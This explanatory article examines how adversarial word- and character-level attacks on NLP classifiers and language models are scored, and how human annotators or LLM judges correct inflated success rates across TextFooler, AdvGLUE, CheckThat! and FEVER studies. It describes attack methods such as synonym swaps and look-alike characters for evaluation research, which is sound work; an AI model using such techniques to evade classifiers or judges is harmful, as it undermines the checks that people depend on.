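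Annotators rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that the original and the rewrite had a similar meaning. A rewrite passed if its average rating was at least 2.5, the middle of the scale. Herel and colleagues call the success rate after this check the real attack success rate. The number of rewrites that passed can be calculated from the published rates.

| Texts | Success rate | Kept the meaning, out of 100 | Real success rate |
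|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 96.4% | 43 | 41.5% |
| Tweets, hate speech task | 69.1% | 39 | 27.0% |
| Tweets, offensive language task | 75.4% | 27 | 20.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 8 | 7.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but on Yelp the figure is 92%. Yelp reviews were by far the longest texts, so when the attack changed about a tenth of their words, it made many replacements, any of which could alter the meaning.

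The test was lenient. A rewrite could pass even if two of the five annotators disagreed that the meaning was similar, because three ratings of 3 and two of 2 average 2.6. Annotators also had to ignore typos and grammar and judge whether the texts had a "similar meaning", a wording that favours texts that share most of their words. A stricter question would probably have lowered the real success rates further.

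Hauser and colleagues arrived at an even lower estimate, that only about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, but they based it on workers' judgments of single replacements, not complete texts. The other attacks they tested did worse than TextFooler. For each attack, ten workers judged 100 replacements, and the share with an acceptable average rating was 13% for PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary database, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

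The estimated share of valid successes is about 1% for BAE and 4% for TextFooler, so the paper's abstract reports that 96% to 99% of the attacks fail to preserve meaning. The TextFooler figure is not far from the 8% that Herel and colleagues' annotators accepted on Yelp, but far below the 43% they accepted on short film reviews, where the attack needs fewer replacements.

The same abstract also reports attack success rates below 5%, but these result from a defence, not from human checking. The defence trains BERT on texts with replaced words and then combines its predictions for several altered versions of each input.

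### Forbidding invalid rewrites during the search

Morris and colleagues instead changed the attack. *Is BERT Really Robust?* had claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it. Morris and colleagues had ten people rate each of 100 successful examples per dataset. The ratings for preserved meaning averaged 3.28 out of 5, close to "not sure". They then used people's ratings to find settings that would produce better examples.

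TextFooler has two similarity thresholds, one for replacement words and one for the whole text. To set the first, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping them would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They chose a minimum similarity of 0.90, whereas TextFooler had accepted 0.50. With that threshold fixed, they generated examples at five whole-text thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 from each. At 0.98, raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. Their new attack, TFAdjusted, applies both thresholds and a grammar checker at every step of the search.

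| Texts | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The word threshold lowered the success rate the most. Without it, success on Yelp would have been 74.6% instead of 5.3%. Removing the sentence threshold raised the rate to 22.9%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

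The fall from over 80% to under 20% doesn't measure how many of TextFooler's successes were invalid, though the ratings suggest that many were. When people check the output afterwards, an invalid rewrite counts as a failure even if the attack could have found a valid one by searching longer. A filter that works during the search lets the attack try another rewrite, which can increase the number of valid successes. But it also blocks valid rewrites that score below the threshold, and those are never counted.

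**Herel and colleagues' results show both effects.** They built a new similarity filter, SPE, from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, to separate opposites such as "good" and "bad" better than the Universal Sentence Encoder does. With SPE, TextFooler's raw success rate on short film reviews fell from 96.4% to 89.0%, while its real success rate rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. On Yelp, the real rate rose from 7.2% to 36.7%. The search had skipped some bad rewrites and found better ones. SPE may have had an advantage on Yelp, since one of its classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews.

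Strict thresholds instead understated how often attacks could succeed. When Herel and colleagues ran TFAdjusted with the Universal Sentence Encoder, it succeeded on only 0.3% of the short film reviews. By a lenient standard, their annotators had found valid rewrites by the ordinary TextFooler for 41.5% of the reviews, so the stricter attack missed nearly all of these.

In one example published by Morris and colleagues, a negative review called a film "a passable date film", and TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable". Most readers would probably accept that change, but the stricter attack, TFAdjusted, found no version it could use. In another review, TextFooler changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one, so TFAdjusted's failure there is clearly an improvement.

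Hauser and colleagues criticise the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 for excluding replacements that their own workers had accepted. They tested intermediate values, comparing each rewrite with the original text. With a word threshold of 0.70 and a sentence threshold of 0.90, TextFooler succeeded on 11.6% of news articles and 25.2% of Yelp reviews. Raising the word threshold to 0.80 reduced these rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. No annotators checked the resulting texts, so we can't tell from these rates which setting is right.

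Loose filters can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of the older Genetic attack because TextFooler accepted worse rewrites. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints on short film reviews, Genetic succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's loose settings and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's search still needs far fewer queries.

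Three of the studies tested TextFooler on single sentences from film reviews, with very different results:

| Study | Before | After | What caused the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95.4% | 9.0% | Two automatic filters, then people |
| Morris and colleagues | 86.6% | 10.6% | Stricter thresholds during the search |
| Herel and colleagues | 96.4% | 41.5% | People only |

The two lowest figures come from different procedures, so their agreement is a coincidence. The annotators' acceptance rates are more comparable. AdvGLUE's annotators accepted 37% of the TextFooler examples they saw, and Herel and colleagues' accepted 43%. These rates don't measure the same thing either, because the first group judged the label under a strict voting rule and the second judged the meaning under a lenient one. But both suggest that human checking alone cuts TextFooler's success on short film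 reviews by somewhat more than half, much less than the nine-tenths that the other two corrections imply.

### What still fools the models

Some attacks still work after all this filtering. One example that passed TFAdjusted's strict thresholds changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive, although the sentence is still clearly negative.

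Models from 2021 did badly on AdvGLUE as a whole. DeBERTa, the best model Wang and colleagues tested, averaged 92.7% on ordinary GLUE but 60.9% on AdvGLUE. BERT fell from 85.8% to 33.7%. BERT and RoBERTa scored low partly because the benchmark kept only examples that had fooled versions of both. But the examples also fooled models that weren't used to select them, such as DeBERTa and T5.

These averages include examples that did not go through the human check described above. Of the 4,978 test examples, 1,760 are either texts with an added distraction, such as a random web address, or examples that people wrote or built from templates. Wang and colleagues considered these valid by design or already checked. On the 672 examples from sentence-level attacks, the 2021 models scored between 41% and 64%, so they made many errors on valid rewrites of whole sentences.

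Newer models do better on AdvGLUE. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for testing the safety and security of language models, reports scores for each task. The last row gives the accuracy of individual AdvGLUE workers on ordinary examples.

| | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 85% | 87% | 90% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemma4-31B | 79% | 79% | 88% | 86% | 85% |
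| Grok 4 | 79% | 65% | 96% | 80% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 74% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude-4.5 | 68% | 54% | 89% | 82% | 68% |
| People, ordinary examples | 89% | 80% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Gemini 3 scores within a few points of the human figures or above them, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The comparison with 2021 is only approximate. Wang and colleagues used a hidden test set, while the recent percentages correspond to whole numbers of examples in AdvGLUE's small public development set, which suggests they were measured on it. If so, they are based on 81 examples for RTE and 78 for QQP. The public examples have also been online since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training.

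The scores also don't measure how well these models would withstand a new attack, because the rewrites were designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and nobody searched for weaknesses in GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Deniz and colleagues also don't list the models' accuracy on the same sentences before the attack. Claude-4.5's 54% on MNLI might therefore reflect the rewriting, or it might reflect a different boundary between "neutral" and "contradiction", which people also disagree about.

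Wrong labels would lower every model's score, and some of AdvGLUE's published examples look doubtful. In one, the original questions were whether someone can learn mixed martial arts at 26 and whether they can at 24. A sentence-level attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which makes the two questions the same. The benchmark still labels them as different, so the answer "equivalent" is marked wrong. In another example, AdvFever rewrote a remark that the video game was probably more fun than the film. The result begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film" and is still labeled negative, though it is too garbled to have a clear sentiment.

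Two examples can't show how common such errors are in the full set. Deniz and colleagues' results for AdvGLUE++, a later collection of adversarial GLUE examples, give a stronger reason for caution. On its RTE questions, which have two possible answers, the 20 models in their detailed comparison scored between 42% and 58%, about what guessing would give. The same models scored between 78% and 96% on AdvGLUE's RTE questions. Very effective attacks or rewrites that no longer fit their labels could explain the difference, and only people reading the examples could tell which.

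## Can automatic filters or LLM judges replace annotators?

Similarity scores can't replace annotators, because a rewrite can reverse a sentence's meaning and still score as a close match. LLM judges (large language models asked for a verdict) come much closer to human judgment. In one test, the better of two judges agreed with the majority of crowd workers as often as a single worker did. But most of these tests used ordinary text or word-level attacks. Even a fairly accurate judge can also produce a badly wrong success rate when most of an attack's output is invalid.

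### What each check measures

*Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) includes a pair of Czech sentences that translate as "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work". The sentences contradict each other, so a fact-checking label has to change, but in Czech they differ by only two letters ("chodí" and "nechodí").

Embedding similarity, which the Universal Sentence Encoder uses, compares two lists of numbers, one for each sentence. A model learns those numbers mostly from the contexts in which words appear, so sentences about the same person doing the same thing get similar lists, even if one of them contains a "not".

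BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, pairs the word with its closest match in the other sentence, and averages the similarities. If "Jan goes to work" is compared with "Jan does not go to work", then "Jan", "to" and "work" match exactly, "goes" matches "go", and only "does" and "not" lack a good match. Suppose, for illustration, that the four good matches score 0.95 and the two leftover words 0.60. The average is then 0.95 for the words of the shorter sentence and 0.83 for those of the longer one, and the combined score is 0.89. The problem is that BERTScore, in its basic form, gives "not" no more weight than "to".

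BLEURT is a language model trained to rate how well one sentence matches another, from about 0 for unrelated sentences to 1 for identical ones. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) preferred it to BERTScore partly because its training data included contradictions, which they expected to help with negation. But *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) gives an example in which the version they used, BLEURT-20, scored a negated sentence at 0.67. That paper also introduces NegBLEURT, a version designed to detect negation, but an attack can still reverse a review without negation by changing "best" to "worst".

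An entailment filter applies the test of paraphrase that Nighojkar and Licato used, in which each sentence must follow from the other. Neither sentence about Jan follows from the other, so a model that classifies them correctly rejects the pair. The test is too strict if the paraphrase only has to keep the original's label.

An LLM judge takes instructions in plain language, so researchers can ask it about a paraphrase's label, its overall meaning or a single detail. The verdict depends on the wording of the request, the model and the cut-off for acceptance.

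### The CheckThat! 2024 competition

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion chose BLEURT for BODEGA, their benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Most attack studies set a minimum similarity and then count successes. The three researchers saw no good way to pick that minimum, because nobody knows how many words of a news story can change before its label stops being right. BODEGA instead gives each rewrite a graded score:

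**BODEGA score = confusion × meaning × character similarity**

Confusion is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Meaning is the BLEURT score. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. For the Czech sentences, two added letters in a text of 21 characters give 1 − 2/21, or 0.90. A rewrite that reversed the sentence's meaning and changed the prediction would still score 1 × 0.67 × 0.90, or about 0.61, if its BLEURT score were 0.67.

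One of the paper's examples shows how small edits can mislead. A sentence from a propaganda task began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and called the Trump administration firm with Russia. A word-level attack changed "Despite" to "Given", and the classifier stopped flagging the sentence. Przybyła and colleagues call this a good-quality example. The propaganda label probably still applies, since "hysteria" is as loaded as before, but the meaning has changed because the hysteria now supports the conclusion instead of failing to undermine it.

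*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used this score. Six teams attacked three classifiers on five tasks and were ranked by their average score over all 15 combinations. The organisers then had people check 100 successful examples from each team, all from the fact-checking task and from attacks on one classifier, a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks. One participant and one organiser compared each rewrite with its original, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether it preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two annotators was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two raters.

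The last three columns of the table cover only the fact-checking attacks on that classifier.

| Team | Main changes | Average BODEGA score, all tasks | Predictions changed | BLEURT score | People: meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Replaced words | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Replaced or deleted words | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
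| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replaced words | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |

TextTrojaners came second in the competition even though only 7% of its checked examples kept their meaning, while SINAI came last with 99%. This mismatch is only partly due to how meaning was measured. SINAI had the highest BLEURT score of the six teams but scored poorly overall because it changed the prediction on only half of the fact-checking texts. Still, the rank correlation between BLEURT scores and human verdicts across the six teams is only 0.09. TextTrojaners and OpenFact, for example, had higher BLEURT scores than MMU_NLP, whose examples kept their meaning 96% of the time.

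Multiplying the share of changed predictions by the share of altered texts that kept their meaning gives a rough corrected success rate for the fact-checking attacks. MMU_NLP would lead with 65%, followed by TurQUaz with 62% and SINAI with about 50%. The competition's top two teams would come last, with 11% and 7%.

BODEGA's scoring of fact-checking texts may have understated how much some attacks changed the meaning. Each text consists of a passage of evidence and a claim, and an attack may alter either. BODEGA computes BLEURT separately for each part and averages the two scores. If the evidence is unchanged and scores 1, and a reversed claim scores 0.67, the text still averages about 0.84.

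TextTrojaners' method also selected for a high score. The team's later paper, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025), explains that the attack finds several versions that change the prediction and returns the one with the highest BLEURT score. Of the attack's 100 checked examples, 63 had changed their meaning and 30 made no sense. The team attributes the changed meanings to the language model's replacement words, which may be antonyms, and suspects that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

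The organisers chose fact-checking for the human check because small edits matter so much there. The annotators' instructions listed altered names, years and places as examples of changed meaning, so a rewrite could fail even if its true-or-false label stayed the same. The 7% is therefore weak evidence about TextTrojaners' attacks on other kinds of text, such as long news articles. SINAI's 99% is also limited, because the check did not measure whether readers distrust a message with oddly shaped letters, which the organisers point out they may. Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues (2024) report in *SINAI at CheckThat! 2024* that many of their successes on short texts came from removing punctuation marks.

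None of the six teams relied on whole-sentence paraphrases. TurQUaz tried prompting language models to paraphrase, but its character changes worked better. The scoring formula also discourages paraphrasing, because a paraphrase with a character similarity of 0.5 can't score above 0.5, however well it keeps the meaning.

### GPT-4 as a judge of word-level attacks

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, compared similarity scores with judgments by people and by GPT-4. The last two columns give the success rate after removing rewrites that changed the meaning. A2T is a synonym-based attack with unusually many constraints.

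| Attack | Success rate | BERTScore | Universal Sentence Encoder | After human check | After GPT-4 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 95.7 | 86.1 | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 94.7 | 86.3 | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| FGA | 94.3% | 95.3 | 85.8 | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 96.0 | 86.5 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 95.1 | 86.9 | 11.7% | 13.3% |

The similarity scores barely distinguish the attacks. All five BERTScores are within 1.3 points of each other, while the success rates after human checking range from 11.7% to 45.2%. BAE has the highest Universal Sentence Encoder score but the fewest valid successes.

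GPT-4's results are within 7 percentage points of the human ones for every attack. The ranking is also the same, except that FGA moves ahead of PWWS, which people had rated almost equal to it. GPT-4 was a usable substitute for human annotators in this experiment for comparing word-level attacks.

Similar totals don't show that GPT-4 judged individual rewrites correctly, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. Zhou and colleagues report a consistency rate of 0.99 between GPT-4 and people, but they count two scores as consistent if they differ by at most one point on a five-point scale. The scores were identical in only 72% of cases. If a rewrite needs a 3 to pass, a human score of 2 and a GPT-4 score of 3 count as consistent even though only GPT-4 would pass the rewrite. Two raters choosing scores at random would differ by at most one point 52% of the time. If nearly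 all rewrites deserved a 1 or a 2, the rate would be close to 100% even for a careless judge.

Scores probably clustered near the bottom. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings of about 12,000 rewrites to train a much smaller judge, based on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Its average scores for different attacks, victim models and datasets ranged from 1.25 to 2.67. It gave exactly the same score as people in 86% of cases, more often than GPT-4 did.

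They also tried different filters during the attack itself and used GPT-4 to judge which successes were valid. These results are averages over four attacks on short film reviews.

| Filter used during the search | Success rate | After GPT-4 check |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack's usual filters | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
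| BERTScore, at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% |
| Small LLM judge, at least 3 out of 5 | 52.3% | 37.8% |

With the strictest Universal Sentence Encoder setting, about three quarters of the successes were valid, but the attacks found valid rewrites for only 3.5% of the reviews instead of 25.6%. Morris and colleagues' strict thresholds caused the same loss. BERTScore at 0.95 did worse than the small judge on both measures. With the small judge, the attacks also found more valid rewrites than with their usual filters. However, the comparison favours the small judge because GPT-4 supplied its training data and marked the results. The small judge was also slow, taking 34 seconds on average per successful example, compared with 3 seconds for the usual filters.

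The small judge made mistakes that a reader would notice. For example, it accepted "almost wasn't needed seeing" as a paraphrase of a reviewer's comment that a show "really wasn't worth seeing".

### False acceptance and false rejection

False acceptances count invalid rewrites as successes and make the attack look stronger than it is, while false rejections discard valid rewrites and make it look weaker. A single accuracy figure does not show how common each type of error is.

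Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, tested an entailment filter on 100 rewrites of chatbot answers. Annotators decided whether each rewrite gave the same amount of usable information as the original. The filter's precision was 90.0%, meaning that people agreed with nine out of ten of its acceptances. Its recall was 72.0%, the share of valid rewrites that it accepted. With the reported accuracy of 73.0%, these percentages imply the following counts:

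| | People: same information | People: different information |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | 54 | 6 |
| Filter rejects | 21 | 19 |

The filter made 27 mistakes, and 21 of them were false rejections. Since 75 of the 100 rewrites were valid, accepting every rewrite would have produced fewer mistakes. The filter is still useful for building a clean dataset, because it raises the valid share from 75% to 90%. It is much less useful for estimating how many rewrites are valid, because it accepted only 60.

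An embedding similarity check with a cut-off of 0.8 did almost as well as the entailment check. Its precision was 88.3% and its recall 70.7%, with one more false acceptance and one more false rejection. That difference is too small to show that entailment works better.

The 90% precision also depends on what share of the rewrites were valid. The filter accepted 72% of the valid rewrites and 24% of the invalid ones. The results in the next table are calculated rather than measured, by applying those two rates to attacks with different shares of valid output.

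| Rewrites that are truly valid | Rewrites the filter accepts | Accepted rewrites that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 48% | 75% |
| 20% | 34% | 43% |
| 12% | 30% | 29% |

The bottom row resembles BAE, where people accepted about 12% of the successes. A researcher who trusted the filter would report 30%, two and a half times the true figure, and most of the rewrites the filter accepted would be invalid. When 75% of the rewrites are valid, the same filter understates the attack's success rate. Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out only when about 46% of the rewrites are valid.

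Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compared two LLM judges with crowd workers. The texts were restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food, without changing the opinion of another, such as the service. Five other workers had labelled both versions. Klein showed the judges 529 pairs in random order, without telling them which version was edited, and asked whether the opinion of each aspect was the same in both.

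The better judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the workers' majority on 92% of pairs. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other four on 90–91%, so the judge was about as good as one more annotator for this question. The other judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed on only 77–84%, mostly because it reported changes that the workers did not see.

Klein accepted an edit only if both judges found that it had changed the intended aspect and nothing else important, and that it still read fluently. This rule rejected 84% of the edits that workers said had failed to change the intended aspect, and 94% of the edits it accepted were correct. But it rejected half of the correct edits, partly for faults that the workers' labels didn't cover, such as poor fluency. Such a rule would remove about half of an attack's valid successes.

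The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. Klein also had a program replace neutral words in restaurant reviews with synonyms, which should leave the opinions unchanged. gpt-oss-120b accepted 92% of these edits and Qwen3-32B accepted 46%. Using the stricter judge could therefore halve the corrected success rate for the same rewrites.

To see what the judges missed, Klein added known errors to edited product reviews that both had accepted, using 50 reviews for each type of error. Reversed opinions passed both judges in 6–8% of cases, usually because only one part of a mixed review had changed. When the opinion became clearly stronger or weaker, gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58–68% of the reviews, while both judges together accepted 16–18%. Changes to minor facts passed both judges in 70–88% of cases because the rule was designed to allow them. Allowing such changes may be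 harmless in sentiment classification, but a minor fact can decide the label in fact-checking.

### Does agreement hold on text selected to deceive?

Researchers often validate a judge on convenient text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested an LLM paraphrase filter on 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark, in which people had rated each pair from completely unrelated to equivalent. Nobody had selected those pairs because they fooled a model. An attack's successes contain more invalid rewrites, which have often already passed a filter.

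*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests LLM judges on a related task, deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and reports that they do much worse when the answers come from models under attack. Such judges score well on ordinary answers, but many did little better than guessing on a test set with equal numbers of answers that humans had labeled harmful and harmless. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either. Harmfulness is not the same as a change of meaning, so these results don't give an error rate for paraphrase checks. They do show that good results on ordinary text are not enough to establish that a judge is reliable on adversarial text.

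One precaution is to keep the judge out of the attack's search. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, altered questions to make language models give answers that a supplied text did not support. An LLM judge decided whether the original and altered questions entailed each other.

Some of Sharma and colleagues' attacks produce thousands of candidates, so these attacks used embedding similarity during the search and the judge only for the final count. This saves money and avoids guiding the search toward candidates that the judge wrongly accepts. Another of their attacks used an equivalence judge to guide the search, so its results need a human check more.

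LLM judges can also be too strict about changes that people ignore. In *perturber*, a software tool that makes small changes to text, Tran (2026) used Llama 3.3 to judge whether 313 altered texts kept their meaning. The judge gave low marks to character changes, although Tran notes that a reader recovers the same meaning. These changes include look-alike letters, which people barely notice but programs process as different characters. The CheckThat! annotators, by contrast, accepted 99% of SINAI's examples.

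A second automatic check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tran found that embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, and so rejected it as an independent check. A judge may also share a weakness with the victim model. Suppose a rewrite praises a film as "not half bad" and the victim model takes this for criticism. A judge that misreads the phrase the same way will decide that the rewrite reversed the review's sentiment and discard a real error by the victim model. Researchers can detect this only by having people read some of the rewrites the judge rejected, as well as some it accepted.

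## How should a corrected success rate be computed and reported?

The simplest correction multiplies the attack success rate by the share of successful rewrites that people accept as valid:

**corrected success rate = attack success rate × valid share of successes**

Iyyer and colleagues (2018) published both numbers for SCPN and back-translation, so the table uses their results as an example. A paraphrase counts as valid here if it preserves the label. The corrected rates and margins of error in the table were calculated from their percentages and do not appear in their paper.

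| Task | Generator | Originals broken | Kept the gold label | Corrected success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% ± 8 | 32% | 29–36% |
| Sentiment (SST) | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% ± 9 | 14% | 12–16% |
| Entailment (SICK) | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% ± 8 | 26% | 24–29% |
| Entailment (SICK) | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% ± 8 | 17% | 15–18% |

For a share s in a sample of n independent rewrites, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). With s = 0.771 and n = 100, the margin is about 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 270 rewrites.

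On film reviews, the gap in label preservation between the two generators could be due to chance, but SCPN's lead in corrected success is much less likely to be. Even if all of back-translation's successes had kept their labels, its corrected rate would be 20.2%, still below the bottom of SCPN's range.

These ranges are probably too narrow. They don't include the sampling error in the 41.8%, and they are calculated as if the 100 rewrites were independent, although several may come from the same original. If the sample contained four rewrites of each of 25 originals, and each set of four was either all valid or all invalid, the margin would be 16 points instead of 8.

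*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with a cluster bootstrap. The data were pairs of comments from reviews of 82 scientific papers, and pairs about the same paper are not independent. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated the result from all the pairs from those papers, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gave the interval. An attack study can do the same by resampling original sentences instead of papers.

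The denominator also needs checking. Iyyer and colleagues describe the 41.8% as a share of held-out examples, which may include sentences that the victim model got wrong before the attack. The model's test accuracy was 83.1%. If its accuracy on the attacked sentences was about the same, the success rate among correctly classified originals would be about 50%, and the corrected rate about 39%.

### Counting originals instead of rewrites

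Iyyer and colleagues counted how many originals the attack broke, but they had workers judge individual rewrites. Multiplying the two percentages therefore gives only an approximate corrected success rate, as it does for Roth and colleagues' trained paraphraser.

Suppose an attack breaks ten originals. Five have one successful rewrite each, and the other five have five each, for a total of 30. Human reviewers accept 23 of these rewrites as valid, or 77%. If the seven invalid rewrites include all five from the first group, only five originals still have a valid successful rewrite. If all seven come from the second group and no original loses all its rewrites, all ten still have one. With 77% of rewrites accepted, anywhere from 50% to 100% of the originals could therefore still count as broken.

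The simple correction is too low when most originals have several successful paraphrases and each is invalid independently of the others. If every broken film review had two successful SCPN rewrites, and each was independently invalid 22.9% of the time, about 95% of those reviews would have at least one valid success. The corrected rate would then be 40%, compared with 32% under the simple correction.

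A direct solution is to sample broken originals, have people label all the successful rewrites of each, and count the originals with at least one valid rewrite. This takes more annotation and gives annotators more chances to accept an invalid rewrite. If they wrongly accept 5% of invalid rewrites, and these mistakes are independent, an original whose ten successful rewrites are all invalid has a 40% chance of being counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem when a judge selects among many chatbot responses, and recommends validating the complete procedure, including the selection.

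### Potency in the FEVER competitions

Fact-checking researchers use a measure called potency, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. They tested six systems that label a claim as supported, refuted or impossible to verify from Wikipedia. A system's FEVER score is the share of claims for which it gives the right label and, where the label requires evidence, also finds a complete set. If c is the share of an attack's claims that are correct, then

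**potency = c × the average of (1 − FEVER score) over all systems**

Suppose that 80% of an attack's claims are correct and that two systems score 40% and 60% on them. Their average shortfall is 50%, so the potency is 80% × 50% = 40%.

| Attack | Raw potency | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules for rewording and negating claims | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
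| Ribeiro and colleagues' replacement rules, best version | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| Paraphrase | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The paraphrase attack replaced nouns and adjectives with related words from a dictionary database, then translated the sentence into another language and back. It had the highest raw potency of all the attacks but the lowest after correction. Because Thorne and colleagues checked only about 100 claims per attack, its corrected potency could be from 16% to 28%, but even 28% is well below the figure for unmodified claims.

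A claim counted as correct only if it was grammatical, followed the task's guidelines and had the right label. Some paraphrases failed because they replaced a name with a pronoun, so the share that kept their label may have been higher than 34%.

Unmodified claims have a potency of 43% because the systems already made many mistakes on them. Potency therefore differs from an attack success rate, which excludes errors that existed before the attack.

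Potency also uses the correctness rate of all the attack's claims, while the correction for SCPN used the valid share of its successes. Invalid rewrites are more common among the successes, so the potency formula removes too few of them. In the earlier illustration, 90% of the 1,000 rewrites kept their label. The weaker classifier's raw success rate was 17%, which the formula reduces to 15.3% (0.9 × 17%), although only 9% of the rewrites caused real errors. For the better classifier, the formula gives 10.2%, when the rate of real errors was 1.8%.

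Scoring the systems only on correct claims avoids this problem. In the illustration, the weaker classifier would get 90 of the 900 correct rewrites wrong, or 10%, and the better one would get 2% wrong. *DeSePtion* (2020), a paper by a team in the FEVER 2.0 competition, describes the organisers' "adjusted potency" as the potency of the correct examples. But the formula in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) is the product given above, even though the organisers had checked every submitted claim.

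The names for these rates also vary. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) uses "potency" for what Thorne and colleagues call raw potency, and "adjusted potency" for the corrected figure. A reader who sees only the word "potency" can't tell whether the figure excludes invalid claims.

In FEVER 2.0, the correction separated two teams that would otherwise have been almost level. If the organisers used the published formula, NbAuzDrLqg had a raw potency of about 80% and TMLab about 79%. But 64.71% of NbAuzDrLqg's claims were correct, compared with 84.81% of TMLab's, so their final potencies were 51.54% and 66.83%.

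TMLab's paraphrase attack shows why potency is hard to apply to ordinary text classifiers. On its nine correct claims, all eight systems had a FEVER score of zero because they failed to find the evidence, even though they gave the right label 43% of the time on average. For a classifier that outputs only a label, the error rate on those claims would be 57%, not 100%.

### Verified error rates

When people write adversarial examples from scratch, there is no original sentence to alter, so researchers count confirmed errors per attempt. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), a collection of entailment examples. Each writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a second sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. At least two other people then had to confirm the label of each apparent error, and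 a third person checked it if the first two disagreed.

**verified error rate = confirmed model errors ÷ all examples written**

If writers produce 1,000 examples, the model disagrees with the intended label on 185, and checkers confirm 95 of those, the verified error rate is 9.5%. These are roughly ANLI's overall figures.

| Round | Unverified error rate | Verified error rate | Confirmed share of errors |
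|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |
| All | 18.54% | 9.52% | 51% |

The models in the second and third rounds were stronger, and a smaller share of their apparent errors was real. The selection effect described earlier would produce this pattern, but the passages and the number of attempts allowed also changed between rounds, so selection may not be the only cause.

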